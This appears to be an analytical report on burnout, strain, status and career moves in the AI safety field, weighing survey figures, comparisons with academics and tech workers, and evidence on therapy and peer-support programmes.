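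A newcomer who believes the common view may put a lot of effort into looking clever and too little into being easy to work with. But colleagues can't observe a work ethic directly, only signs of it, such as who is still in the office at night, who answers messages at weekends and who keeps posting results. If hard work earns respect mostly when others can see it, people have a reason to put in long hours even when the extra hours achieve little. Berg and colleagues didn't study working hours, so this is only a plausible consequence of their result.

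They also found that most alignment researchers disagreed that alignment and capabilities research are mutually exclusive, but predicted that the community would see them as incompatible. Some people may be turning down lab jobs, or feeling guilty about accepting them, because they expect disapproval that few of their colleagues feel.

AE Studio recruited almost everyone in its survey through posts on the forum LessWrong, most respondents were under 30, and opinions may have changed since 2024. The survey is better evidence about the online alignment community than about safety teams at Google DeepMind or researchers in China.

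### Low-status label, sought-after job

People who think safety work has low status can point to the word "doomer". The writer Jasmine Sun discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Qureshi's write-up calls it Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for a pessimist who is sceptical of technology and lacks initiative. Some of the stigma dates back to at least 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its organisers wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and hoped that a list of prominent signatories would make it easier.

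In September 2025, however, Kidd wrote that applications to MATS had been growing by 70% a year, which would increase them nearly fivefold in three years. Citing Josh Landes, he also reported that applications to BlueDot Impact's courses were growing 4.7-fold a year. He did not give the underlying numbers for either rate. BlueDot's courses require much less commitment than a full-time fellowship, so growth in their applications reflects curiosity about the field more than plans to work in it.

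AI safety itself is probably growing more slowly than the 70% a year that Kidd raised as a possibility. The headcounts given earlier, 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of about 40% a year. If applications grow by 70% and jobs by 40%, applications per job rise by about a fifth each year. Some of that rise may come from the same people applying to more programmes, or from AI tools that make applications quicker to write. But MATS accepts only about 5.5% of applicants, which makes it hard to believe that ambitious people avoid the field.

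Donors deliberately created some of this demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this produced trained people for labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A field with paid fellowships and well-connected mentors would attract applicants even if nobody outside it admired the work.

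Safety work can be both sought after and low in status, because "doomer" describes an attitude, while an alignment job at Anthropic is a position at one of the world's most valuable companies. A researcher can have the job and avoid the label by talking about reliability and security instead of extinction. There is good evidence that people trying to enter the field want safety jobs. The stronger evidence of low status comes from decisions about resources, and the Superalignment team is still the clearest case, though that case is now more than two years old.

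It's unclear how many applicants want to do safety work and how many mainly want to work at a lab. An older forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, criticized 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety when some looked more like lobbying or engineering support. Anyone who took such a job would have gained a lab's prestige while doing little safety work. METR now offers salaries close to those at the labs, though without equity, so it would be useful to know how many people with offers from both choose METR.

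## How common burnout and strain are

In a 2026 survey of people working on AI risk, animal welfare and other large problems, 59% reported some experience of burnout. Surveys of ordinary technology workers give similar figures. No published survey compares safety staff with capabilities staff, so nobody knows which group has more burnout.

### The 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described his team's survey results on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, put the sample at about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

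They chose the psychological challenges they faced from a list.

| Challenge | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
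| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges from the list. The nine shares in the table add up to an average of only 4.1 per person, so the list probably had other items. People also tick things on a list that they wouldn't have brought up themselves, which makes six ticked items less alarming than six volunteered problems. For example, 22% chose fear of death from the list, but only about 9% mentioned it when asked to describe their challenges in their own words.

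Fifty-two percent said the strain hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back on the work or leaving it.

Even so, Greenberg said very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder, though he gave no percentage. Someone who worries about AI every evening and feels guilty about taking Sunday off could report trouble switching off, guilt and anxiety without being close to a clinical diagnosis. One respondent wrote that the feeling of having done enough for the day "almost never arrives".

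The survey may also have missed some benefits. It asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, on a scale that started at zero, so respondents couldn't report that the work had helped. A couple of them complained about this, saying that having something to do had made them feel less hopeless.

### How reliable the 59% is

If Greenberg's team had picked respondents at random, the usual 95% margin of error would be

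1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who reported burnout and n is the number who answered. Greenberg didn't say how many people answered this particular question, so the table covers the possible range.

| Respondents | Margin of error | Range around 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.4 points | 47–71% |
| 80 | ±10.8 points | 48–70% |
| 110 | ±9.2 points | 50–68% |

These ranges are wide, and they don't account for the bigger problem that respondents selected themselves. What appears to be the recruitment notice, posted by Clearer Thinking on the Effective Altruism Forum, invited people to take a survey about "psychological challenges" in their work. People who felt fine had little reason to spend five to 15 minutes on it.

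A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose burned-out people were r times as likely to respond as everyone else. The odds of burnout among respondents would then be r times the odds in the whole field, so

true odds = observed odds ÷ r

Among respondents, 59% were burned out and 41% were not, which gives odds of 1.44. If burned-out people were twice as likely as others to respond, the true odds would be 0.72, and 42% of the field would be burned out. If they were three times as likely, the share would be 32%. But burned-out people might instead be too tired to answer surveys, and if they were half as likely to respond, the share would be 74%.

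Recruiting 1,100 respondents in the same way would reduce the margin of error to about three points, but the true figure could still be 42% or 74%.

My best reading of the direction would be only a guess, but the invitation's subject makes an overestimate more likely than an underestimate.

A survey of 303 people in effective altruism several years earlier has the same problem. It was also about mental health, and 71% of respondents had a diagnosed mental disorder or suspected they had one. The analysts concluded that there was a selection effect, but they couldn't tell whether the movement or the survey attracted people with disorders. Most respondents to a larger and more representative survey of the movement in 2022 said their involvement was neutral or good for their mental health. That survey has the opposite bias, because people who left after a bad experience were less likely to take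 it.

The 59% also isn't specific to AI safety. The invitation was open to people working on climate change, global health and nuclear risk, including some who had already stopped, and Greenberg didn't report results separately for each cause. If 40 of 80 respondents worked on AI safety, the margin of error for that group alone would be about 15 points, even with random sampling.

It also doesn't show how many people were burned out at the time. Greenberg described it as "some experience with burnout", so someone who had burned out for a few months and then recovered could reasonably have ticked the box.

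### The estimate of lost output

A forum post about these results includes an estimate that its author got from Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic. The estimate is that the AI safety field loses 6–7% of its total output to poor mental health, with an 80% confidence interval of roughly 3–13%. For the 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 headcount, this would be like losing about 70 full-time workers.

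The estimate carries little weight. Nobody has measured output in AI safety, let alone how much of it strain destroys, so any such figure has to rest on assumptions. One simple way to get 6.5% is to take the 52% who reported at least a moderate effect and assume that each loses an eighth of their output:

0.52 × 0.125 = 0.065

The total would be 2.6% if each person lost 5% instead, and 13% if each lost 25%. The survey has no data that would help choose between these figures. The 52% also comes from the same self-selected sample, only part of which worked on AI. The post's author had only skimmed the model's report, but he found its conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

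The older survey of 303 people did record hours. Over two weeks, respondents worked 16,737 hours, missed 1,758 because of mental illness and missed 1,899 for other reasons. The hours missed because of mental illness were 8.6% of all hours worked or missed. This is only weak support for the model's estimate, because most people in the sample had or suspected they had a disorder, and the figure doesn't include work done badly.

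One reader of the post raised a different objection. People who believe the stakes are enormous may be more anxious but also work harder. Counting only the output lost to anxiety would then overstate how much the field would gain if people cared less.

### Other evidence from safety organisations

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had gone on leave or quit because of psychological difficulties, according to the Korean article *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). This is stronger evidence of serious strain than a survey answer, since taking leave is a bigger step than ticking a box. But it is weak evidence of how common such strain is, because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and "several" could be a small share of them. Some people in almost any organisation of that size will take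 leave for their mental health at some point, so it would help to know the rate at a similar government body.

A larger survey may provide better figures. In February 2026, Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, began a survey of mental health and productivity in effective altruism. It promised to publish the results, but none seem to have appeared yet. The survey covers the whole movement, so it will only help here if it reports results for AI safety separately.

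### Comparison with early-career academics

Most respondents to the 2026 survey were young and fairly new to their field, so doctoral students and postdocs are a natural comparison. The academic figures people quote alongside the survey come from a forum commenter who asked GPT to find them. The figures are from several studies that asked quite different questions.

| Problem | 2026 survey | Academic figure | Who the academics were |
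|---|---|---|---|
| Work-life boundaries | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 doctoral students in a 2019 survey by the journal Nature |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 doctoral students in Australia |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms | 15,626 doctoral students in a review of nine studies |
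| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression | Doctoral students in the same review |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns | About 7,600 postdocs in another Nature survey |

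Few of these rows are directly comparable. Someone who has imposter thoughts twice a year could tick the box in Greenberg's survey but wouldn't count towards the Australian 42%. The Berlin researchers answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were lonelier than usual, but the 24% includes only the severe cases.

The last row is the closest match, since both surveys asked about leaving because of psychological strain. Academics fare slightly worse, and the real difference may be larger because the 45% includes people who only thought about working less. But the Nature survey also relied on people who chose to respond.

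The anxiety and depression rows are the most misleading. The 54% of people working on AI risk and similar problems includes anyone who worries about their work, while the 17% of doctoral students had symptoms at a clinical level, so the figures don't show that the first group is three times as anxious. It's fairer to compare the 17% with Greenberg's statement that very few of his respondents seemed to have a disorder. On that measure they may have been healthier than doctoral students, although it's hard to be sure without a number or the cut-off his team used.

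The academic figures also vary a lot. According to the same commenter, the postdoc survey found rates of 39.3% for symptoms of anxiety disorders and 26.5% for depressive disorders. The anxiety rate is more than twice the one in the review. The comparison has no good academic benchmark for burnout. The only study it cites outside the table covers 62 psychology students at one Canadian university.

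The comparison gives no good reason to think that strain is more common in AI safety than in early academic careers, but it can't show that the rates are equal either. Readers who argued about the comparison on the forum mostly disagreed over what causes the strain in each field, which the percentages can't show.

### Comparison with technology workers

Many safety researchers could have been software engineers, so burnout in the technology industry is another benchmark. Segal and Rachitsky (2026) found in *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* that 55.7% of technology workers were at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7% a year earlier, and that 26.2% were very or completely burned out.

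Segal and Rachitsky's 55.7% is slightly below Greenberg's 59%, but it excludes people who felt only slightly burned out, who would probably tick "burnout" on Greenberg's list. Under the same definition, technology workers might well have a higher burnout rate than Greenberg's respondents.

However, burnout was generally less common at smaller companies. At those with ten people or fewer, 42% were at least moderately burned out. Most safety nonprofits have perhaps a few dozen employees, so the right benchmark for them may be between 42% and 55.7%. A burnout rate at a small nonprofit that looks normal for the industry could still be high for an employer of its size.

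Neither group was a random sample. Segal and Rachitsky ran their survey through a newsletter about product management and careers, and they didn't report AI labs separately. Researchers were among the most worried groups, with 51% anxious about job security. But these appear to be mainly people who study how customers use a product, not scientists who train models, so the figure shouldn't be quoted as evidence about AI research.

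In an older poll, Blind, an app where employees discuss work anonymously, asked more than 11,000 people at 30 large technology companies whether they were suffering from burnout. According to Business Insider, 57% said yes. The three surveys produced similar figures (56%, 57% and 59%), but they used different questions and sampled different people, so much of the agreement is probably luck. They still suggest that it is normal for more than half of knowledge workers to say yes when asked about burnout in loose terms.

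### Working hours at the labs

For capabilities staff, the available evidence is mostly about working hours. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees working on the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025). Some AI start-ups asked for more, such as Rilla, where nearly all of the 80 or so employees worked a "996" schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours). That August, *The Pulse #142* (Orosz, 2025) described weeks of 80 hours or more as increasingly normal at AI start-ups.

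The most extreme figures come from the frontier labs. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarises an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that top researchers and executives regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Staff said they were worn down but kept these hours by choice.

In 2026 the BBC interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's summary, some people at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. A former technical employee of OpenAI worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, and now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except before major releases. Workers at Meta described late nights, weekend work and feeling on call even when they weren't working, which sounds much like the trouble switching off that 68% reported in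 Greenberg's survey.

These accounts make it very likely that some lab staff work extremely long hours, but they don't show the average. Reporters look for striking cases, people estimate their own hours, and a 90-hour week before a launch shows little about the rest of the year. The former OpenAI employee's account is more useful than the 90-hour figure because it describes "most weeks", but it covers only one person.

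The reports also don't separate capabilities staff from safety staff. The Wall Street Journal's article on 100-hour weeks opened with Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher who no longer had time for social media. Batson works on interpretability, a field of safety research, so his example isn't evidence of how long capabilities researchers work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, where both kinds of team work around the same model releases, safety researchers may keep much the same hours as their capabilities colleagues and have more in common with them than with people at nonprofits.

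Long hours aren't the same as burnout. Two people who work 80 hours a week can be in very different states, depending on whether they chose the hours and when they expect them to end. People can also enjoy their jobs while burned out. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 79% of technology workers enjoyed their jobs at least moderately, even though more than half were burned out.

Some AI researchers have written about the strain themselves. In *200Bn Weights of Responsibility*, Hill (2024) wrote that the boom had raised salaries but also brought "a unique set of stresses" to people working in AI. *Burning out*, published by Interconnects, says the opening of a Wall Street Journal article captured how the previous year or two had felt. Both essays are about AI work in general, which suggests that the strain isn't limited to safety work, but they can't show how many others feel the same.

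### What a direct comparison would need

To compare burnout well, researchers would need to ask safety and capabilities staff at the same labs the same questions at the same time, and include people who had recently left. They would also need to ask about seniority and hours, so that they didn't mistake a difference between a young safety team and an older pre-training team for an effect of the work.

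Even that survey might not detect a difference, because the labs have so few safety researchers. The 2025 headcount had about 90 in technical roles. If all 90 responded, along with 900 capabilities researchers, and burnout rates were around 50%, the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A five-point gap could easily be missed. Surveying the 373 safety staff in Olson's looser count would improve the odds, but it would include people whose jobs are quite different from research.

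Frontier AI labs could probably compare burnout across teams more easily than outsiders could. Large employers often survey their staff about workload and wellbeing, and some labs may already have results by team, but none appears to have published any.

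## What causes the strain, and what has been tried against it

People in AI safety blame their strain on fear of catastrophe, launch deadlines, insecure jobs, weak managers, a closed social world and secrecy. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. Most of the evidence comes from therapists' impressions and people's accounts of their own workplaces, which can show how a cause might work but not how many people it affects.

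### Belief in catastrophe

Learning about a risk of human extinction can feel good at first. Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours about his survey, felt she had learned something important and had a chance to work on a problem that few others took seriously. Before the interview, she spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on such risks and gathered that this early excitement is common.

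Someone who believes that everyone might die within a decade can end up in a long, low-level state of emergency, staying alert for danger, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to slow down. Greenberg thinks the constant checking makes things worse, because the brain never gets more comfortable with the threat. Guilt also makes it hard to rest, since an evening of board games could have been spent reducing the risk. A senior programme manager in the field has suggested that this is why burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours.

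Greenberg replies that constant work is a poor way to achieve even the most urgent goal. An athlete who cares only about winning the Olympics still rests. But the value of rest depends on how much time someone thinks is left. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for a year, burns out and does nothing for six months, while another works 40 hours a week throughout. After 18 months both have worked 3,120 hours, but at the end of the first year the first researcher was 1,040 hours ahead. Someone who expects the decisive moment within a year could accept Greenberg's argument and still choose not to rest. A commenter on a LessWrong post about psychological support similarly warned that help suited to one forecast could be harmful under another.

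Some people may also overwork because they want admiration. Greenberg described an unhealthy competition over who can work the hardest. Rodriguez admitted that part of her wants people to see her working hard, although she had told herself it was all for impact. Rodriguez's account is one person's introspection, but it fits the incentive, described earlier, to work hard where colleagues can see it. If the motive is common, calming people's fears about AI won't be enough to stop them overworking.

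### Deadlines set by model launches

People who test AI models from outside the labs have little control over their deadlines, because the labs decide when to release the models. If a lab brings a launch forward, the testers have to work faster or test less.

This seems to have contributed to the strain at the UK AI Security Institute. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported, under the headline "AI staff complain of mental toll over fears of threat to society", that some staff there had taken leave and some had received professional counselling. Four people familiar with the situation linked these difficulties to intense testing before new models came out and to how unexpectedly fast AI was spreading and improving.

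The newspaper had four sources, so it is fairly likely that it got the basic facts right. But the sources may all have been describing the same few colleagues, and an employee who had counselling may never have stopped working. The sources also named both workload and alarm about AI as causes, so their account can't show which did more harm.

The institute's work on Mythos, a model Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, gives some idea of the pace. According to The Star, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April. Its staff may have started before the announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days.

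If deadlines are a major cause, strain should rise before launches and fall afterwards. Capabilities staff should show the same pattern, since they work towards the same launches.

### Insecure jobs and weak management

A fellow on a ten-week programme has to start looking for the next position almost immediately. Each week also affects the mentor's recommendation, so taking a few days off can feel risky. Postdoctoral researchers face similar uncertainty, but their contracts usually last for years.

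This path from insecurity to exhaustion is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in AI safety. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026), a newcomer far from the field's main networks, describes repeatedly mistaking signs of poor mental health for failures of discipline. The depressive feelings went back many years, so the search for a safety job can't have caused all of them. But someone who mistakes poor mental health for laziness is likely to respond by working harder, and such a competitive field makes that mistake easier.

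The main account of weak management comes from one participant in the Generator Residency, who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation in Berkeley. The participant reports that several residents were surprised by basic problems in working with more senior people, such as unclear expectations, poor communication and forgotten tasks. Some of the senior people were excellent in an emergency but much less reliable when nothing was urgent. The participant suspects that a field built around very high stakes rewards people for handling emergencies and neglects everyday reliability.

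Unclear instructions from a manager waste a junior researcher's time and may also lead them to conclude that they aren't good enough, which could worsen the imposter syndrome that many people report. The shortage of senior researchers probably adds to the problem, because supervisors with too many juniors have less time to explain what each should do. Bad managers exist in every field, and nobody has compared those in safety with those elsewhere.

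### Work, housing and friends in one community

The same observer saw "a fair amount of burnout" at the residency and described one resident who arrived with good connections and was fairly sure about making a major life change to work in AI safety. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some safety work they had already been doing.

The strain seemed to come from more than workload. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and people in the San Francisco Bay Area's safety community can work, eat lunch and live together, and go to the same events. They may not get a single hour of the day without someone mentioning AI. A colleague of the observer was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of people around him.

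This is one person's view of an unusually intense place. The observer also had a reason to look for such problems, since they end the account by recruiting people for a project on how safety work affects relationships with family, old friends and former colleagues. The project is planned for autumn 2026 and is meant to include interviews with some of those relatives and friends, which should help because they knew the researchers before the researchers entered the field.

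Too little contact with the community may be just as hard. Someone who returned to Philadelphia after visiting the Bay Area wrote that thinking about AI safety elsewhere was "a bit crazymaking", because almost nobody around them understood. A tight community can relieve this loneliness, but it can also make it harder to stop thinking about work. It also makes it harder to leave a job, since a researcher who quits may lose friends or housing. Moving out of the Bay Area could therefore help some researchers and harm others.

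### Secrecy and therapy

Lab employees often sign non-disclosure agreements, and some safety researchers avoid discussing dangerous findings, such as a way to get a model to help with a weapon. A LessWrong post argued that these people can't tell an outside therapist what is upsetting them.

A reader asked whether OpenAI actually stops researchers from talking to therapists or whether this was hypothetical. The answer matters because a contract that forbids all discussion of work would be a serious barrier to therapy, while one that protects only technical details would leave an employee free to discuss fear, exhaustion or a cruel manager. Researchers may also say less than their contracts allow because they aren't sure where the limit is. A lab could easily fix that by telling staff in writing what they may discuss in therapy.

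Secrecy affects capabilities staff too, so it is a weak explanation for any extra strain among safety staff. The exception would be someone who has found a serious danger in an unreleased model and can't tell anyone outside the company.

### Whether the strain is distinctive

The comparison with early-career academics in the previous section started an argument over whether work on extinction risk harms people in a special way. The commenter who posted the figures doubted it, arguing that AI safety has recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism, competition for status and uncertain careers. In the commenter's view, people in the field prefer to blame the weight of the world's problems because that is more flattering than ordinary overwork.

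Another commenter replied that academia is a poor comparison because it is notorious for low pay, too many doctoral graduates and insecure jobs. AI safety has plenty of money, the commenter argued, so if its people suffer just as much, the cause must be something else. The commenter suggested that constant exposure to possible catastrophe could produce compassion fatigue (exhaustion from caring about others' suffering) or something like the trauma of people who work with victims.

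The first commenter answered that a well-funded field can still employ many people insecurely, and pointed to the fellowships, short grants and repeated applications described earlier. This reply, the strongest in the exchange, removes the reason to think that similar rates of strain must have different causes, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same.

Similar burnout rates in two groups don't show that the burnout has the same cause. Suppose 30% of people in a secure, ordinary job burn out, and that either a short contract or daily work on extinction would raise this to 50%. Academics on short contracts and safety researchers in permanent jobs would then have the same burnout rate for different reasons. To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare groups that differ in only one possible cause.

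| Comparison | If work on extinction risk causes the strain | If ordinary working conditions cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in permanent jobs and on short grants | Strain is high in both groups | Strain is much higher on short grants |
| Safety and capabilities staff at one lab with similar hours | Safety staff fare worse | The two groups are similar |
| Safety researchers studying extinction and everyday harms, on similar contracts | Those studying extinction fare worse | The two groups are similar |
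| The same people over several years | Strain rises after alarming AI incidents | Strain falls when someone gets a longer contract |

Comparing safety and capabilities researchers within a lab doesn't isolate the effect of fearing extinction, because many capabilities researchers fear it too. A survey would have to cover people's beliefs as well as their work. Even then, a link between pessimism and burnout wouldn't show which caused the other, because depression can make the future look worse.

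AI safety may also attract people who were already anxious. Greenberg describes himself as a natural worrier, and such people may be quicker to take a frightening argument seriously. Fellowships could test this by surveying applicants before choosing whom to accept, then following those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out. Any difference in strain between these similar groups would be due to the fellowship or to the disappointment of rejection, and a later survey, once the disappointment had faded, could help separate the two causes.

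On present evidence, ordinary working conditions probably explain much of the strain, because people in other jobs with the same conditions complain of similar problems. But they don't easily explain why about a fifth of Greenberg's respondents reported a fear of death, and staff at the UK institute don't live from grant to grant. Working conditions and the expectation that the world will end could both contribute, and someone on a three-month stipend who expects the world to end may suffer from the combination.

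If contracts and managers cause most of the strain, a funder could do more by offering two-year grants than by paying for specialist therapists. Universities have studied such problems for longer, although the commenters agreed that academia has done a poor job of solving its own.

### Therapists and coaches

The effective altruism movement has directories of therapists and coaches, including MentNav, which lists about 80 providers. A coach who has worked professionally for nearly five years reported getting perhaps a dozen inquiries from the movement outside its conferences, and taking on fewer than half of those people. The coach concluded that there were enough providers but that people who needed help weren't asking for it.

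That is one coach's experience, and the coach admits to not marketing very hard. People may also look and find nobody suitable. The person who publicised Greenberg's survey in a forum post had not found the existing directories very helpful when looking for a therapist.

One possible reason for the strain is that many therapists don't know much about AI. Ramaiz (2026), a clinician, writes in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* that clients can spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs. Ramaiz plans to offer licensed therapists two free online classes in January 2027 and to publish a directory of those who complete them. The project focuses on California, New York and London.

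This could help with a problem Greenberg raised. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, a therapist may ask an anxious client to weigh the evidence for a fear. That works well for a client who thinks a friend hates them because of an unanswered text, but badly for one who has spent years studying AI risk and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who understands this could skip the debate and work on sleep, rest or compulsive news-checking instead. Two classes may be enough to teach that much, but there are no results yet.

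### Peer-led groups

Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab is the programme with the most data. For 12 weeks, participants meet online for 90 minutes a week with four to six peers and a trained volunteer facilitator. With practice between sessions, the programme takes four to five hours a week. A clinical psychologist supervises it. Rethink Wellbeing (2026) reports that it has supported more than 230 people from effective altruism, including staff at the Center for AI Safety. Grants cover the cost, and participants pay a deposit of up to $200, which is refunded if they attend and complete the surveys.

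Its operations lead told forum readers that earlier groups suggested a gain of four to eight productive hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) explains where the higher figure comes from:

2.7 + 5.2 = 7.9 hours

On average, participants worked 2.7 more hours a week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into another 5.2 hours. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore comes from how productive people felt.

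The average also leaves out people who stopped answering. Of the 59 who started, eight dropped out and three didn't complete the survey in week 12. If those 11 gained nothing, the average for everyone would be 6.4 hours:

7.9 × 48 ÷ 59 = 6.4

The lack of an untreated comparison group is a bigger problem. People tend to sign up for this kind of programme when they are struggling, and some would have felt better three months later without it. Participants also knew they were getting help, which could have led them to rate their own productivity more generously.

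Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for 2024, but the registry entry for the study it ran, *Global controlled trial on effects of an online self-help program*, says participants chose among four versions of the programme. One replaced the group with a single partner, one had fewer guided sessions, and one used a different therapy. Every version offered some kind of help, so if all four groups improved, the study could not show whether the versions worked or most people would have recovered anyway.

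Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges that its figures are changes within individuals and "not causal estimates", and it has submitted a paper to a journal. It also reports replicating its results for a third year, with about six of the eight extra hours going to "impactful" work. The replication makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't account for people who would have recovered anyway, since they would appear in every year's results.

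The organisation has an interest in reporting a large gain, since it used its 2024 evaluation to ask readers for $30,000 in donations. It valued the productivity gain at around 20 times the programme's cost, but that assumes the eight-hour gain lasts a full year, and the results come from week 12.

Randomised trials of CBT courses led by laypeople give some independent support, and Rethink Wellbeing says they show benefits similar to individual therapy. But *Efficacy of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Online Self-Help Group for Depression*, a randomised trial, notes that few randomised trials have tested online self-help groups for depression, and that earlier studies mostly looked at unstructured peer support. A treatment that reduces depression also may not add eight hours to a person's working week.

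Rethink Wellbeing could run a better test fairly easily by randomly assigning half its applicants to start now and half to start three months later, then comparing the two groups before the second begins. If the change in productive hours has a standard deviation of 12 hours a week, the trial would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of eight hours a week, and about 280 to detect a gain of four. Rethink Wellbeing's programmes had roughly 150 participants in 2024.

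An individual doesn't need to wait for that trial. The programme takes about 54 hours, so someone who really gained four hours a week would recover the time in about 14 weeks.

### Changes at work

Many fellowships now have staff responsible for participants' wellbeing, but according to the LessWrong post about psychological support, they are often too busy to act before a problem becomes serious. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes building therapy or resilience sessions into fellowships and offering free services to the whole field. It gives about $300,000 as a guess at the cost of all its proposals.

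That would pay for only a modest version. Rethink Wellbeing says therapy or coaching usually costs $100 to $200 an hour. At $150, ten sessions for each of the roughly 120 people offered places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort would cost $180,000. Offering the same to 2,000 fellows would cost $3 million, so a programme for the whole field would have to use group sessions or count on some people not taking up the offer.

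The same proposal recommends helping newcomers see that some disaster scenarios require many separate things to go wrong. This suits a student who met these ideas last month and may never have considered how likely each one is. Greenberg's warning about debating the evidence suits experienced researchers, who have probably already considered this.

One person hoping to enter AI safety proposed writing down limits on work before starting a job and sharing them with the manager, so that colleagues wouldn't be surprised when someone took a break. Others have called for training managers and for giving less social credit to people who push themselves hardest. An organisation will find it hard to make that last change just by announcing it, because junior staff will notice whom it promotes.

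A commenter from another safety-critical industry described working groups where people responsible for similar problems at different companies met regularly to compare what they were seeing. The groups existed to solve technical problems, but the commenter found that they also made dealing with difficult safety issues less lonely. Safety researchers at competing labs could form similar groups within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, and people who would never join a support group might still come.

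## Who leaves, where they go and what reasons they give

About 80% of MATS alumni still work in AI safety, by the programme's own count, so leaving the field seems fairly uncommon. Leaving a particular employer is much more common. People who resign publicly from frontier labs mostly say they fear the technology or no longer trust their company's leaders, but these public statements would leave out anyone who left quietly for better pay.

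### Four kinds of move

Press reports of an "exodus" from a company rarely make clear how many people left the field and how many only changed employer. The table separates four kinds of move and gives the best figure for each.

| Move | Best available figure | Main problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit to lab | None | Tax returns show who left but not where they went |
| Safety to capabilities | 1.4% to about 10% of fellowship alumni | Sources define capabilities work differently |
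| Lab to outside work | 20–36% of new hires gone within two years | Covers all staff and includes moves to rival labs |
| Out of the field | Perhaps 10% of MATS alumni | Obtained by subtraction |

Pay should encourage moves from nonprofits to labs more than any other kind of move, but nobody has published a rate for them. Individual cases suggest mixed motives. One MATS alumnus who paused a doctorate to join an Anthropic alignment team in 2024 hoped to do useful safety research, learn how a frontier lab works, and build career capital and savings. In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic, even though he thought this kind of technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future.

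Estimates of how many people move into capabilities work differ. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one respondent out of 72 (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS had first published 7%, then found that it had counted people who finished the programme too late or answered after the deadline. Including the two late answers from eligible cohorts gives three out of 74, or 4.1%.

The researcher who reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships estimated that about 30 (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of those 30 may do policy or security work, and the estimate leaves out anyone doing capabilities research at a smaller company. The highest estimate of the share in capabilities work comes from a forum comment by someone at MATS, who put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to those in capabilities jobs at 8 to 1. If 80% work in safety, then 10%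 work in capabilities and 10% do something else.

Part of the difference is probably due to who answered, since people who had gone to work on capabilities had little reason to fill in a survey about their impact on alignment. The rest may come from work that is hard to classify, such as post-training.

People in the field also disagree about how much these moves matter. One commenter imagined a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a fellowship sent 500 people into each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, so safety would gain even though half the fellows went into capabilities. The person at MATS thought that one new safety researcher might offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, though they didn't consider 10 a crazy figure. A critic replied that some safety techniques work only on current models and mainly help companies release the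 next one sooner, in which case some people counted as safety researchers may belong in the capabilities group.

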